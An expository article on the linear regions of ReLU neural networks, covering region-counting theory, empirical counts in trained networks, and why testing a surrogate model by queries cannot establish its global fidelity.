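# Linear regions of ReLU networks and the limits of checking a surrogate model by queries

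## What are linear regions, queries and surrogate fidelity?

A ReLU network is a neural network in which each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. ReLU is short for rectified linear unit, and Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, describe it as the most commonly used activation function. Because its neurons follow this rule, a ReLU network splits the space of possible inputs into pieces and computes a single linear formula on each piece.

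A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a short decision tree or a list of rules, fitted to reproduce a network's outputs, usually because people can read it but not the network. People usually check a surrogate by running both models on a set of inputs and comparing the outputs. The network often has far more linear regions than the number of inputs anyone can test, so it matters what this comparison can establish about untested inputs.

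### From one neuron to a whole network

Take a neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. It computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and outputs max(0, z). The inputs at which z is exactly zero form a straight line. With more than two inputs they form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. On one side of it the neuron is off and outputs zero; on the other side it is on and outputs z. Either way, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the output is affine on each side, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. (Most authors say "linear" when they mean affine.)

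Huchette and colleagues give an example with three such neurons side by side:

- α outputs max(0, 2.3x₁ − 1.9x₂ + 0.6)
- β outputs max(0, −0.9x₁ − 0.7x₂ + 4.8)
- γ outputs max(0, 3x₂ − 5)

At the input (1, 1), the three sums are 1.0, 3.2 and −2, so α and β are on and γ is off. If the network's output is the total of the three units' outputs, it equals 4.2. At every input where α and β are on and γ is off, the output is the sum of the first two formulas, 1.4x₁ − 2.6x₂ + 5.4. When x₂ rises above 5/3 while α and β stay on, γ turns on and adds its formula, so the output becomes 1.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.4. The two expressions are equal where x₂ = 5/3, so the output changes slope at that line but doesn't jump.

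The same thing happens in deeper networks. Write the weights of each layer as a matrix W and its biases as a vector b. Once we fix which neurons are on, the ReLU rule in a layer amounts to multiplication by a matrix D with a 1 on the diagonal for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. A network with two hidden layers then computes

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Multiplying this out gives Tx + t, where T = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and t is the sum of the terms that do not involve x. The network is therefore affine wherever D₁ and D₂ are fixed, and it is nonlinear overall only because D₁ and D₂ change from one part of the input space to another.

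### Activation regions and linear regions

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, distinguish two ideas that, they note, many papers conflate. An activation pattern lists which hidden neurons are on and which are off for a given input. An activation region is the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern. It is always convex, meaning that a straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. This is because each neuron contributes one linear inequality under a fixed pattern, and the inputs that satisfy a set of linear inequalities form a convex set.

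A linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network computes one affine function. This definition depends only on the function, not on the neurons that produce it. Every linear region consists of one or more activation regions, so a network never has more linear regions than activation regions.

The borders between linear regions lie where individual neurons switch on or off. A first-layer neuron switches along a hyperplane. A later-layer neuron receives piecewise linear inputs, so its switching surface is flat inside each region formed by the earlier layers but can bend where it crosses a border between those regions. Such a surface is usually called a bent hyperplane.

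Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, draw a small network with two inputs, three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The first-layer neurons cut the plane along three lines into 7 regions, a triangle and the 6 regions around it. The second-layer neuron's boundary is a closed ring of six segments around the triangle. It cuts each of the 6 outer regions in two and leaves the triangle whole, so the network has 12 + 1 = 13 regions.

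The following weights produce the same layout. The three first-layer neurons compute x₁ − 1, x₂ − 1 and −x₁ − x₂ − 1, each followed by the ReLU rule. Neuron 4 adds their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies the rule again to give the network's output. In the triangle, all three first-layer neurons are off, so neuron 4's sum is −1 throughout and its boundary cannot pass through. Where only neuron 1 is on, the sum is x₁ − 2 and the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 2. Where neuron 2 is also on, the sum is x₁ + x₂ − 3 and the boundary follows the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 3. The boundary closes after six such segments. The network's output on each piece is as follows.

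| First-layer neurons that are on | Output inside the ring (neuron 4 off) | Output outside the ring (neuron 4 on) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no such inputs |
| 1 | 0 | x₁ − 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | x₁ + x₂ − 3 |
| 2 | 0 | x₂ − 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | −x₁ − 3 |
| 3 | 0 | −x₁ − x₂ − 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | −x₂ − 3 |

The table lists a formula for each of the 13 activation regions. Seven of these regions have the same formula, lie next to each other and together fill the ring, so they make up a single linear region. The network therefore has 13 activation regions but only 7 linear regions.

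This merging happens because the second layer has only one neuron, and when that neuron is off, nothing from the first layer gets through. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that, for generic weights, neighbouring activation regions can share an affine function only if some entire hidden layer is off along the border between them. Generic weights have no exact coincidences, such as boundaries that happen to line up, and weights drawn at random are generic with probability 1. Presumably only an unusual input would switch off every neuron in a layer of several hundred. Hanin and Rolnick show that the two counts are generically very similar, and they differ so much in the example because its second layer is tiny.

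With special weights the gap can arise for other reasons, and the count can then depend considerably on the definition. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature, and a few papers in which confusing them had caused small errors. One of their examples is a network with two inputs and six hidden neurons, all of whose weights are 0, 1 or −1. It has 7 activation regions, two of which are half-lines with no area, but only 3 linear regions. One of the three, where the output is −x₂, covers the lower half-plane and a 45-degree wedge above it, so it is not convex. Huchette and colleagues use "linear region" for what Hanin and Rolnick call an activation region. Comparing published counts therefore requires checking which definition each paper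 uses.

### Queries and surrogates

A query is one run of the network on a chosen input, with the output recorded. The query budget is the number of queries that time, money or access allows. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) formalize this in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*. A method with a budget of m queries chooses m inputs, sees the network's output on each, and returns a function that is supposed to resemble the network. It may choose inputs at random, and it may base each choice on earlier outputs. It can't use any other information about the particular network.

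A returned function that people can read is a surrogate in the sense used above. Local surrogates are meant to hold only near one input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, defines global surrogate explanations as interpretable models that approximate the original across the entire feature space, meaning all possible inputs. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) also distinguishes local from global surrogates, but its formula for designing a surrogate scores faithfulness on a stated "use set" of inputs, so the inputs a surrogate is claimed to cover may differ from those it is scored on.

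Fidelity is how closely the surrogate matches the network. It does not measure whether the network is right. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found surrogates that matched a network closely but predicted the data worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data. This is a reason to use surrogates carefully, but it is a separate problem from whether the surrogate matches the network.

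### Average and uniform fidelity

Saying that a surrogate "matches the network" can refer to either average fidelity or uniform fidelity. Average fidelity measures how closely the surrogate matches the network on average over inputs drawn from a stated distribution, while uniform fidelity measures how closely it matches at its worst input in a stated domain.

The 13-region network shows how far apart the average error and the worst error can be. Let the domain be the square in which x₁ and x₂ both run from −10 to 10. Suppose that 99.9% of the inputs that arise in practice fall inside the ring, and the remaining 0.1% sit at the corner (−10, −10). A surrogate that always outputs 0 is exactly right on 99.9% of these inputs. At the corner, the network outputs 18, its highest value anywhere in the square, so the surrogate's error is largest there. The average error is 0.018 and the worst error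 is 18, a thousand times larger.

Measured fidelity also depends on the score. Eshbaugh uses R², which compares the surrogate's squared error with the variance of the network's outputs. This surrogate has an R² of roughly zero, despite 99.9% agreement on the same distribution, because nearly all of the variance comes from the corner. If the corner inputs never arise, agreement rises to 100%, but the worst error over the square is still 18.

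Such gaps also occur in examples that weren't built to have them. Berner and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one input. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, nearly seventy times as much. Their network imitated a known formula, whereas a surrogate imitates another network, but the two ways of measuring error are the same. They argue that average accuracy is not enough in security-critical uses, or wherever the inputs in actual use come from a different distribution than the inputs used for scoring.

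Researchers who study model extraction, the copying of a network by querying it, have names for this distinction. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) calls a copy functionally equivalent if it gives the same output as the original on every input. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) describes fidelity extraction as a close match on specific data distributions. A functionally equivalent copy has perfect fidelity on all distributions, as the 2019 paper observes, but a copy with high fidelity on one distribution may differ from the original on inputs outside it. The 2019 paper adds that realistic distributions tend to concentrate on a thin, low-dimensional part of the input space, which makes fidelity much easier to achieve than functional equivalence.

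### Three meanings of coverage

Suppose that queries to the 13-region network have landed in each of the seven pieces inside the ring and nowhere else. What share of the network's behaviour have those queries probed?

Coverage is 7 out of 13 activation regions (54%), but 1 out of 7 linear regions (14%). The ring encloses 16.5 of the square's 400 units of area, about 4%, and 99.9% of the probability under the distribution described above. All four figures are correct, so a report that gave one of them as "coverage" would be close to meaningless unless it said what was being covered.

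Even these figures overstate how much the queries check, because they count the whole piece around each query, although a query is a single point with no area. Determining an affine function of two inputs takes three queries that do not lie on one line, and with d inputs it takes d + 1. The person making the queries must also know that they all fall in the same piece, which cannot be determined from the outputs alone.

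A share of regions counts every region equally, whatever its size. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) treats each region's volume as a property to measure, alongside its shape and number of borders. More regions also don't necessarily mean more distinct behaviour. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis of trained networks in which many linear regions had similar affine functions. A share of volume, by contrast, depends on the domain. The regions outside the ring extend forever, so the ring's share of the whole plane is zero, and the 4% depends partly on the size of the square chosen.

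Share of probability is what most people care about in practice, and it is the only one of the three that average fidelity gives information about. *Context-Adaptive Inference* uses the word "coverage" in roughly this sense, for the fraction of test cases on which a local surrogate fits acceptably. But that fraction applies only to the distribution that supplied the test cases. Regions that contain data can also differ systematically from empty ones, so what holds in the former may not hold in the latter. Gaines and Bi examined networks trained on house prices and on two sets of images, and found that regions containing training data tended to have more neighbours than the average region.

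A claim of global fidelity covers every input in a domain, but queries test only a finite number of them. Suppose someone queries the 13-region network at a thousand points inside the ring and gets zero each time. A network that outputs zero everywhere would give the same results, and so would one whose ring had a different shape but enclosed the same points. A surrogate that always outputs zero is perfect for the all-zero network but badly wrong for the others, so these results can't establish its global fidelity.

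Some claims about all inputs can be proved. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a method by Emine and colleagues that shrinks a collection of decision trees without changing its prediction on any possible input. The method searches for an input on which the old and new versions disagree, corrects the new version, and repeats until no such input exists. It can establish that none exists because it works on the trees themselves. Someone who can only run a network can also search for disagreements, but can't tell that none are left without some further assumption about the network.

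## How many linear regions does theory predict?

The predicted number of regions can mean either the largest number that any choice of weights can produce or the number to expect from typical weights. With a single hidden layer, the two numbers are the same and have an exact formula.

### One hidden layer

Each neuron in a single hidden layer switches along one hyperplane, so counting activation regions means counting the pieces into which m hyperplanes cut a space of d dimensions. Assume generic weights and write R(m, d) for this count. With no hyperplanes there is one region. Now add the hyperplanes one at a time. The first m − 1 cut the last one into pieces, and since the last one is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, there are R(m − 1, d − 1) of these pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two. Therefore

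R(m, d) = R(m − 1, d) + R(m − 1, d − 1).

Write C(m, i) for the number of ways to choose i things from m. These numbers follow the rule C(m, i) = C(m − 1, i) + C(m − 1, i − 1), and using it to solve the equation above gives

R(m, d) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d).

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) credits this result to Zaslavsky (1975). The formula also gives the maximum, because hyperplanes in special arrangements, such as parallel ones, make fewer regions. Hanin and Rolnick note that the count for randomly drawn weights has no variance.

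In the plane, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 lines make at most 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and 16 regions. A fourth straight line can cross each of the other three once, which cuts it into four pieces and raises the count from 7 to 11. Four neurons in one layer can therefore make at most 11 regions. The network with the ring-shaped boundary makes 13 regions with four neurons because its fourth boundary bends and so has six pieces instead of four.

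Gaines and Bi prove that the same counting rule holds for deep networks in general. Removing one neuron's boundary lowers the number of regions by the number of flat pieces in that boundary. Depth can therefore raise the number of regions only by giving later boundaries more pieces.

If m is at most d, the formula includes every C(m, i), and these add up to 2^m. Every on/off combination of the neurons then occurs for some input, and each extra neuron doubles the count as long as m does not exceed d. If m is much larger than d, the last term dominates and the count is about m^d/d!, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the count by about 2^d.

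### How depth can multiply regions

Montúfar and colleagues constructed deep networks with far more regions than a one-layer network with the same number of neurons can have. The early layers map many separate parts of the input space to the same intermediate values, so the regions created by the later layers are repeated in each part. They call this folding. The following example shows how folding works with two inputs and three hidden layers of 8 neurons.

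1. Divide the first layer into two groups of four, one group for each input. The neurons in the first group output max(0, x₁), max(0, 2x₁ − 2), max(0, 2x₁ − 4) and max(0, 2x₁ − 6).
2. Combine the four outputs with alternating signs, plus, minus, plus, minus. As x₁ goes from 0 to 4, the result rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0, rises to 1 again and falls back to 0. The inputs 0.3, 1.7, 2.3 and 3.7 all give 0.3. The sum needs no extra neuron, because the next layer's weights can include it.
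3. Do the same for x₂ with the second group. The first layer now sends each of 4 × 4 = 16 unit squares of inputs onto one and the same unit square.
4. Let the second layer stretch that square by a factor of 4 and fold it again. This makes 16 × 16 = 256 small squares of inputs, all of which end up on the same unit square.
5. Choose the third layer's weights so that its eight neurons draw eight generic lines whose crossings all lie inside the unit square. These lines cut it into 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 regions, and a copy of this pattern appears in each of the 256 small squares.

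The total is 256 × 37 = 9,472 regions. (The weights in step 1 follow the calculation in the paper's appendix. The list in its main text has biases half as large, which would put the folds at half-integers.)

For d inputs and hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_L, each at least d, the same construction shows that the maximum number of linear regions is at least

⌊n₁/d⌋^d × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋^d × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, d)],

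where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The bound grows exponentially with the number of layers.

By comparison, 24 neurons in one layer make 1 + 24 + 276 = 301 regions. Matching the number of neurons favours the deep network somewhat, because connections between its hidden layers give it more weights. With one output, it has 177 weights and biases. A single layer of 44 neurons also has 177 and makes 991 regions, about a tenth of 9,472.

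The formula was designed for networks with few inputs and is much less informative for networks with many. If a layer has fewer than twice as many neurons as the network has inputs, ⌊n/d⌋ is 1 and the layer doesn't increase the product. For images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and layers of 1,000 neurons, the formula reduces to the count for the last layer alone. A sharper version in the appendix also uses the 216 leftover neurons in each earlier layer, which multiplies the count by 2^216 per layer. Neither version covers layers narrower than the input.

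The weights that produce this many regions may also be rare. Montúfar and colleagues note that every linear region has positive volume, so a small enough change to the weights can't remove any. Random weights therefore have some chance of producing as many regions, but Montúfar and colleagues say the chance may be very small. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives a reason to think that it is. In a construction by Telgarsky, 3n + 4 neurons produce a sawtooth with 2^n teeth. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, most of the linear pieces disappeared.

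### Upper bounds

A network with N hidden neurons has at most 2^N activation patterns, because each neuron is either on or off. For the 24-neuron example, this bound is 16,777,216, far above the 9,472 regions that folding produces.

Counting regions layer by layer gives a better upper bound. Inside any region formed by the earlier layers, the boundaries of the next layer's n neurons are flat, so they cut that region into at most R(n, d) pieces. Multiplying these limits over all the layers gives R(n₁, d) × … × R(n_L, d), which is 37³ = 50,653 for two inputs and three layers of 8. The maximum for that network is therefore between 9,472 and 50,653.

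A narrow layer lowers the bound further. The outputs of a layer with k neurons vary in at most k dimensions, so if k is smaller than d, it can replace d in the factors for all later layers. The network with the ring has 13 regions, one fewer than the bound of 7 × 2 = 14, because the ring can't cut the central triangle.

*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* credits Montúfar (2017) with improving on the trivial bound on the number of linear regions. Hanin and Rolnick cite bounds by Raghu and colleagues (2017) and Serra and colleagues (2018) that take layer widths into account.

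*Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026) fixes the number of parameters P (weights and biases) instead of the widths. With L hidden layers and one output, the number of regions is at most

c^L × P^(d⌈L/2⌉), where c = 1 + 1 + 1/2! + … + 1/d!

and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. One can see where the exponent comes from. A layer of width n contributes a factor of at most c × n^d, and two neighbouring layers of widths n and n′ need n × n′ weights to connect them, so the product of their widths can't exceed P. Pairing up the layers leaves about half as many factors of P as there are layers. For the 177-parameter example this bound is about 15 billion, which is useless for that particular network. It is informative about growth: with the depth and the number of inputs fixed, the maximum grows no faster than a power of the number of parameters.

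These results concern the maximum number of regions. The minimum is always one, since a network with all its weights set to zero computes a constant. The architecture alone therefore allows an enormous range, and narrowing it requires assumptions about the weights.

### The expected number for random weights

In their paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick bound the average number of activation regions when the weights and biases are random. Their Theorem 5 covers feed-forward ReLU networks with one output and no shared weights. This excludes convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at many positions in an image, although the two authors believe that similar results hold for them. The theorem has four conditions:

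- The weights have a joint probability density, so no exact coincidence has positive probability.
- The biases have one too, even given all the weights and the other biases.
- Slopes are moderate. Before its bias is added, each neuron's weighted sum has some slope at each input, and for every k ≥ 1 the average of the k-th power of that slope is at most A^k, for some constant A.
- Biases are spread out. Given everything else in the network, the joint density of any k biases is at most B^k, for some constant B.

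Under these conditions there is a constant T, depending only on A and B, such that in any sufficiently large cube of inputs the expected number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

- (TN)^d/d! if N is at least d, and
- 2^N if N is at most d.

The reasoning is simplest for a network with one input, where activation regions are intervals. Each border between regions is a point where some neuron's weighted sum crosses the threshold set by its bias. The number of regions on an interval of inputs is therefore at most one plus the total number of crossings, so we can bound it by bounding how often each neuron crosses its threshold.

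If the graph of a weighted sum zigzags 100 times between 0 and 1 over an interval of length 1, it crosses every level in between 100 times. But its slope must then average 100 in absolute value, which the third condition rules out if A is moderate. If the zigzags only run between 0 and 0.01, the average slope is 1, but a level drawn from a spread-out distribution will rarely fall in such a narrow band, so the average number of crossings is small. In general, adding up the crossings over all possible levels gives the total distance that the graph travels up and down, which equals its average slope times the length of the interval. A neuron therefore crosses its level at most A × B times per unit of length on average, and N neurons together produce at most A × B × N crossings per unit of length on average.

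The folding network gets around this limit through its slopes. In the example above, each fold after the first makes them four times steeper.

With more inputs, the proof counts corners. Every region that meets the cube has at least one corner there, either inside the cube where d boundaries meet or on one of the cube's faces where fewer do. A corner where k boundaries meet belongs to at most 2^k regions. There are C(N, k) ways to choose the k neurons whose boundaries meet, and the conditions on slopes and biases limit how often the boundaries of a given choice meet. For N well above d, the power N^d and the division by d! come from this count of choices.

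The bound depends on the total number of neurons, N, but not explicitly on the number of layers. Depth could still affect the bound through the constant A. For the usual random starting weights in wide, fully connected networks, Hanin and Rolnick report that A depends on the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths. With equal widths, this sum is the depth divided by the width, so the claim that depth does not matter applies to networks that are wide relative to their depth. They also expect depth to affect how much the number of regions varies from one random draw to the next, even where it does not change the average.

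The theorem does not rule out that training increases A and B, but the region counts Hanin and Rolnick measured during training stayed within a small factor of their starting values.

The bound is also sensitive to the constant T, which is raised to the power d. For 784 inputs, doubling T multiplies the bound by 2^784. Theorem 5 doesn't establish the simpler estimate of N^d/d! regions over the whole input space, which omits T. That estimate comes from a heuristic argument that each neuron adds about as many regions in a late layer as in an early one.

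For two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, the heuristic predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The folding construction shows that, with some weights, the same architecture has at least 34,668,544. Typical networks have "surprisingly few" patterns compared with such maxima.

### Networks with many inputs

The figure N^d/d! is small only when d is small. With one hidden layer of 192 neurons, the exact formula gives 18,529 regions for 2 inputs and about 1.6 × 10^16 for 10 inputs. For 192 inputs or more, it gives 2^192, or about 6 × 10^57.

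Images nearly always have too many inputs for this bound to help. A 28 × 28 image has 784 inputs, and a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528. If the network has no more neurons than inputs, Theorem 5 gives only 2^N, a bound that holds for every ReLU network. The bound is not much better when N is somewhat larger than d. For 784 inputs, N^d/d! drops below 2^N only once N passes about 2,400, roughly three times the number of inputs. For a single layer of 10,000 neurons with 784 inputs, where the first regime does apply, the exact count is still about 10^1,192. So "surprisingly few" regions can still mean a number exponential in the number of neurons or of inputs.

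An upper bound of 2^N does not show that a network really has many regions, but a short argument does. Suppose the first layer has m neurons, with m at most d, and generic weights. Their weight vectors w₁, …, w_m are then linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. It follows that the m equations

wᵢ · x + bᵢ = tᵢ

have a solution x for every choice of the numbers t₁, …, t_m. Pick any of the 2^m combinations of on and off, and set tᵢ = 1 for the neurons that should be on and tᵢ = −1 for the rest. The solution x is an input at which the first layer has exactly that pattern. Inputs with different first-layer patterns also have different patterns in the network as a whole, so the network has at least 2^m activation regions, whatever its later layers do.

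The argument uses only linear independence, so it applies to trained networks as well as random ones, provided that training or pruning hasn't made some first-layer neurons redundant. If m is greater than d, the full formula C(m, 0) + … + C(m, d) replaces 2^m.

One of the networks that Hanin and Rolnick studied takes 784-pixel images of handwritten digits as input and has three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. With generic weights, it has between 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19) and 2^192 activation regions.

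Most of these should be separate linear regions as well, since the counts of activation regions and linear regions are generically very similar.

The 2^m regions are spread over the whole input space, but valid inputs usually fill only a box, such as pixel values between 0 and 1. The solutions x in the argument may lie far outside it. Multiplying all the biases of a network by the same positive number scales the whole arrangement of regions by that number without changing how many there are. With its biases multiplied by 100, the network with the ring still has 13 activation regions, but its central triangle now has corners at (100, 100), (100, −200) and (−200, 100). The square in which both inputs run from −10 to 10 lies inside that triangle, so it meets only one region.

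The box contains all 2^m first-layer patterns if some point strictly inside it lies on all m boundaries at once, because every pattern then occurs arbitrarily close to that point. This happens, for example, if the first-layer biases are zero and the inputs have been shifted so that zero lies in the middle of their range. In other cases, the number of regions in the box must be calculated from the actual weights.

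### Counting the regions of a given network

Stargalla and colleagues show that counting a network's linear regions, rather than bounding their number, is hard in the worst case even when the weights are known. How hard it is depends on the definition of a region.

The six definitions differ in whether regions may be flat, must be connected or must be convex, and in whether two regions with the same affine function count once or twice. The six-neuron example, which has 7 activation regions and 3 linear regions, has 5 regions if flat ones are excluded, and 4 if neighbouring pieces may merge but must stay convex.

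For one hidden layer, a fast method can decide whether there is more than one region, under all six definitions. Finding the exact number is #P-hard under all six, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. No known method for that task has a running time that stays manageable as the logical formula grows. The formula for m hyperplanes is easy to evaluate because it assumes generic weights, whereas the difficulty comes from weights with coincidences. The proof uses weights that encode which points of a graph are joined.

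Deciding whether a network has more than one region is already NP-complete with two hidden layers, under the four definitions based on the function that the network computes. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each input stands for one variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. First-layer neurons detect violated clauses, and others impose a penalty that grows with the distance from the points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The network outputs zero everywhere except in tiny boxes around the points that satisfy the formula. For the formula "(not x₁) and (x₁ or x₂)", the only such point is (0, 1), and the output is nonzero only in a small square around it. If nothing satisfies the formula, the network outputs zero everywhere and has one linear region. A method that decides whether a network has more than one region could therefore decide whether any such formula can be satisfied.

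The same construction shows that deciding whether two networks with two hidden layers compute the same function is coNP-complete, even when all the weights are known.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that even approximating the number of regions is NP-hard for networks with three or more hidden layers. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee, for networks with n inputs, an estimate that is more than 1/(2^n + 1) of the true number and doesn't exceed it. For 20 inputs, such a method would have to distinguish networks with one region from networks with more than a million.

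Activation regions can at least be counted with a modest amount of memory. An algorithm can go through all 2^N on/off patterns of the N neurons and solve a series of linear programs for each to check whether any input produces it. For 24 neurons that means about 17 million checks, which a computer can manage, but for 192 neurons it means about 6 × 10^57.

These are worst-case results, and their proofs use networks designed to be difficult. Stargalla and colleagues leave open whether faster methods exist for normally trained networks, which may have fewer regions.

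## How many linear regions have been counted in actual networks?

Counting activation regions is hard in the worst case, but a computer can list all of them for a small, ordinarily trained network. The longest lists that Gaines and Bi completed average about 5 million regions, for networks with only five inputs. For networks with more inputs, researchers have counted regions along lines, on planes or in small boxes, or have estimated the total. Some of the papers use the terms "linear regions" or "affine regions", but their methods distinguish regions by which neurons are on, so the figures are in effect counts of activation regions.

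### Listing regions by crossing faces

Gaines and Bi start in one region and find the others by moving from neighbour to neighbour:

1. Run the network on any input and note which neurons are on. This pattern identifies the first region.
2. Use the weights to write down one linear inequality per neuron under that pattern. The region is the set of inputs that satisfy all of them.
3. Find the inequalities that form a face of the region, meaning a flat piece of its border. To test one, loosen it slightly, keep the others, and look for the input that breaks the original version by the most. This is a linear program, a problem of maximizing a linear expression under linear inequalities, and standard software solves it quickly. If some input breaks the original inequality, the neuron's boundary is a face. Otherwise the remaining inequalities already imply it.
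4. Cross each face by switching that one neuron in the pattern. This gives the pattern of a neighbouring region. Add it to a queue if it is new.
5. Take the next pattern from the queue and return to step 2. Stop when the queue is empty.

Suppose the search in the network with the ring-shaped boundary starts at (1.2, 1.2), where neurons 1 and 2 are on and neurons 3 and 4 are off. The four inequalities for this region are x₁ ≥ 1, x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₂ ≥ −1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3. The third follows from the first two, so neuron 3's boundary is not a face of the region. The other three enclose a small triangle. Crossing its sides leads to a region where only neuron 2 is on, one where only neuron 1 is on, and one where neurons 1, 2 and 4 are on. The search ends when the queue is empty, after 13 regions.

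In principle, the search finds every region, because any two regions can be joined by a line that crosses the boundaries one at a time. But it solves a linear program for every neuron in every region. With 64 neurons and 5 million regions, that is about 320 million linear programs, and the largest networks took Gaines and Bi up to twelve hours on 32 processors. Someone who can only query the network can't use this method, because writing down the inequalities in step 2 requires the weights.

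### Complete counts and the one-layer formula

Gaines and Bi trained small networks to sort points into three clusters scattered around random centres. They varied the number of inputs from 2 to 5, the number of hidden layers from 1 to 4 and the layer width from 4 to 16, and repeated each combination on five new datasets.

With one hidden layer, the number of regions should be exactly R(m, d), and the counts nearly always match. For 16 neurons and 4 inputs, every network had 2,517 regions, as predicted. For 16 neurons and 5 inputs, the mean was 6,884.87 instead of 6,885, presumably because rounding errors made the search miss a region in a few runs.

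For deeper networks the formula is only a heuristic. The table compares the mean counts for networks with layers of 16 neurons to the formula's values for a single layer with the same total number of neurons.

| Inputs | 2 layers, 32 neurons: measured / formula | 3 layers, 48 neurons: measured / formula | 4 layers, 64 neurons: measured / formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 541 / 529 | 1,141 / 1,177 | 2,128 / 2,081 |
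| 3 | 5,628 / 5,489 | 20,000 / 18,473 | 54,900 / 43,745 |
| 4 | 42,243 / 41,449 | 223,000 / 213,053 | 624,000 / 679,121 |
| 5 | 269,000 / 242,825 | 1.78 million / 1.93 million | 5.03 million / 8.30 million |

In ten of the twelve cases, the measured mean is within 11% of the formula. Both exceptions have four layers. The one with 3 inputs has 25% more regions than the formula gives, and the one with 5 inputs has 39% fewer. The 39% gap is about three times the standard deviation between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

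Narrow layers are a more likely cause of the shortfall from the formula. They limit how many regions later layers can add, as in the upper bounds, and the limit is tighter where only a few of a layer's neurons are on. The shortfall is much larger in networks with narrower layers. With 4 inputs, networks with four layers of 4 neurons had 448 regions on average, compared with 2,517 from the formula. Those with four layers of 8 neurons had about 35,800, compared with 41,449.

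Even where the formula is off, it is far closer to the actual count than the theoretical maximum is. For networks with 5 inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, the folding construction shows that some weights produce at least 99 billion regions, but the trained networks had about 5 million. This agrees with Hanin and Rolnick's argument that typical networks have far fewer regions than the maximum, although three clusters of points are an easy task with little need for more regions.

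### Where complete lists become impractical

Gaines and Bi stopped the search after finding 8 million regions in a network that predicts California house prices from 8 inputs. The network has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, so if its weights are generic, the formula gives the exact total of 1,529,927,642,833 regions, or about 1.5 trillion. The search had found roughly one region in 190,000. At 5 million regions every twelve hours, listing them all would take about 400 years.

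Gaines and Bi also stopped at 8 million regions for a network that classifies CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The early layers of the network reduce each photograph to 10 numbers, and they counted the regions that the last two layers of 64 neurons form in the space of those 10 numbers, rather than in the space of pixels. For MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, they completed the list, but only for three layers of 8 neurons acting on 5 numbers.

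### Earlier estimates and counts on slices

To get around this limit, Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, estimated the number of regions over the whole input box, where each of the 784 MNIST pixels can take any value between 0 and 1. This was feasible because their networks were tiny, with 22 neurons in two hidden layers and 10 output neurons. They included the output neurons in the activation patterns, so each network had at most 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, patterns.

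Their lower bound comes from random parity constraints, such as requiring that an odd number of neurons 3, 8 and 20 be on. Each constraint rules out about half of the remaining patterns, so if a network has 1,024 patterns, it takes about ten constraints to rule them all out. Repeating the procedure with new constraints gives a lower bound that holds with a known probability, 95% in their experiments. The bounds were similar in order of magnitude to the exact counts, and for networks with many regions the method was orders of magnitude faster than counting.

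Serra and Ramalingam also tightened the upper bound by using the trained weights to find neurons that cannot switch in some or all parts of the box. This closed 98% of the gap between the best earlier bound and the true count for hidden layers of 21 neurons and 1 neuron, but none of it for two hidden layers of 11.

Hanin and Rolnick used larger networks but counted regions only on slices of the input space. They added neurons one at a time, from the first layer to the last, and kept a list of the polygons that the neurons' boundaries cut the plane into. A new neuron's weighted sum is affine within each polygon, so its boundary cuts the polygon exactly when the sum is positive at one corner and negative at another.

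The MNIST counts cover regions on planes through the origin and two training images. Before training, a network with N neurons had about N²/2 regions on such a plane, or about 1,800 for three layers of 20 neurons. Over 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the count fell slightly and then recovered.

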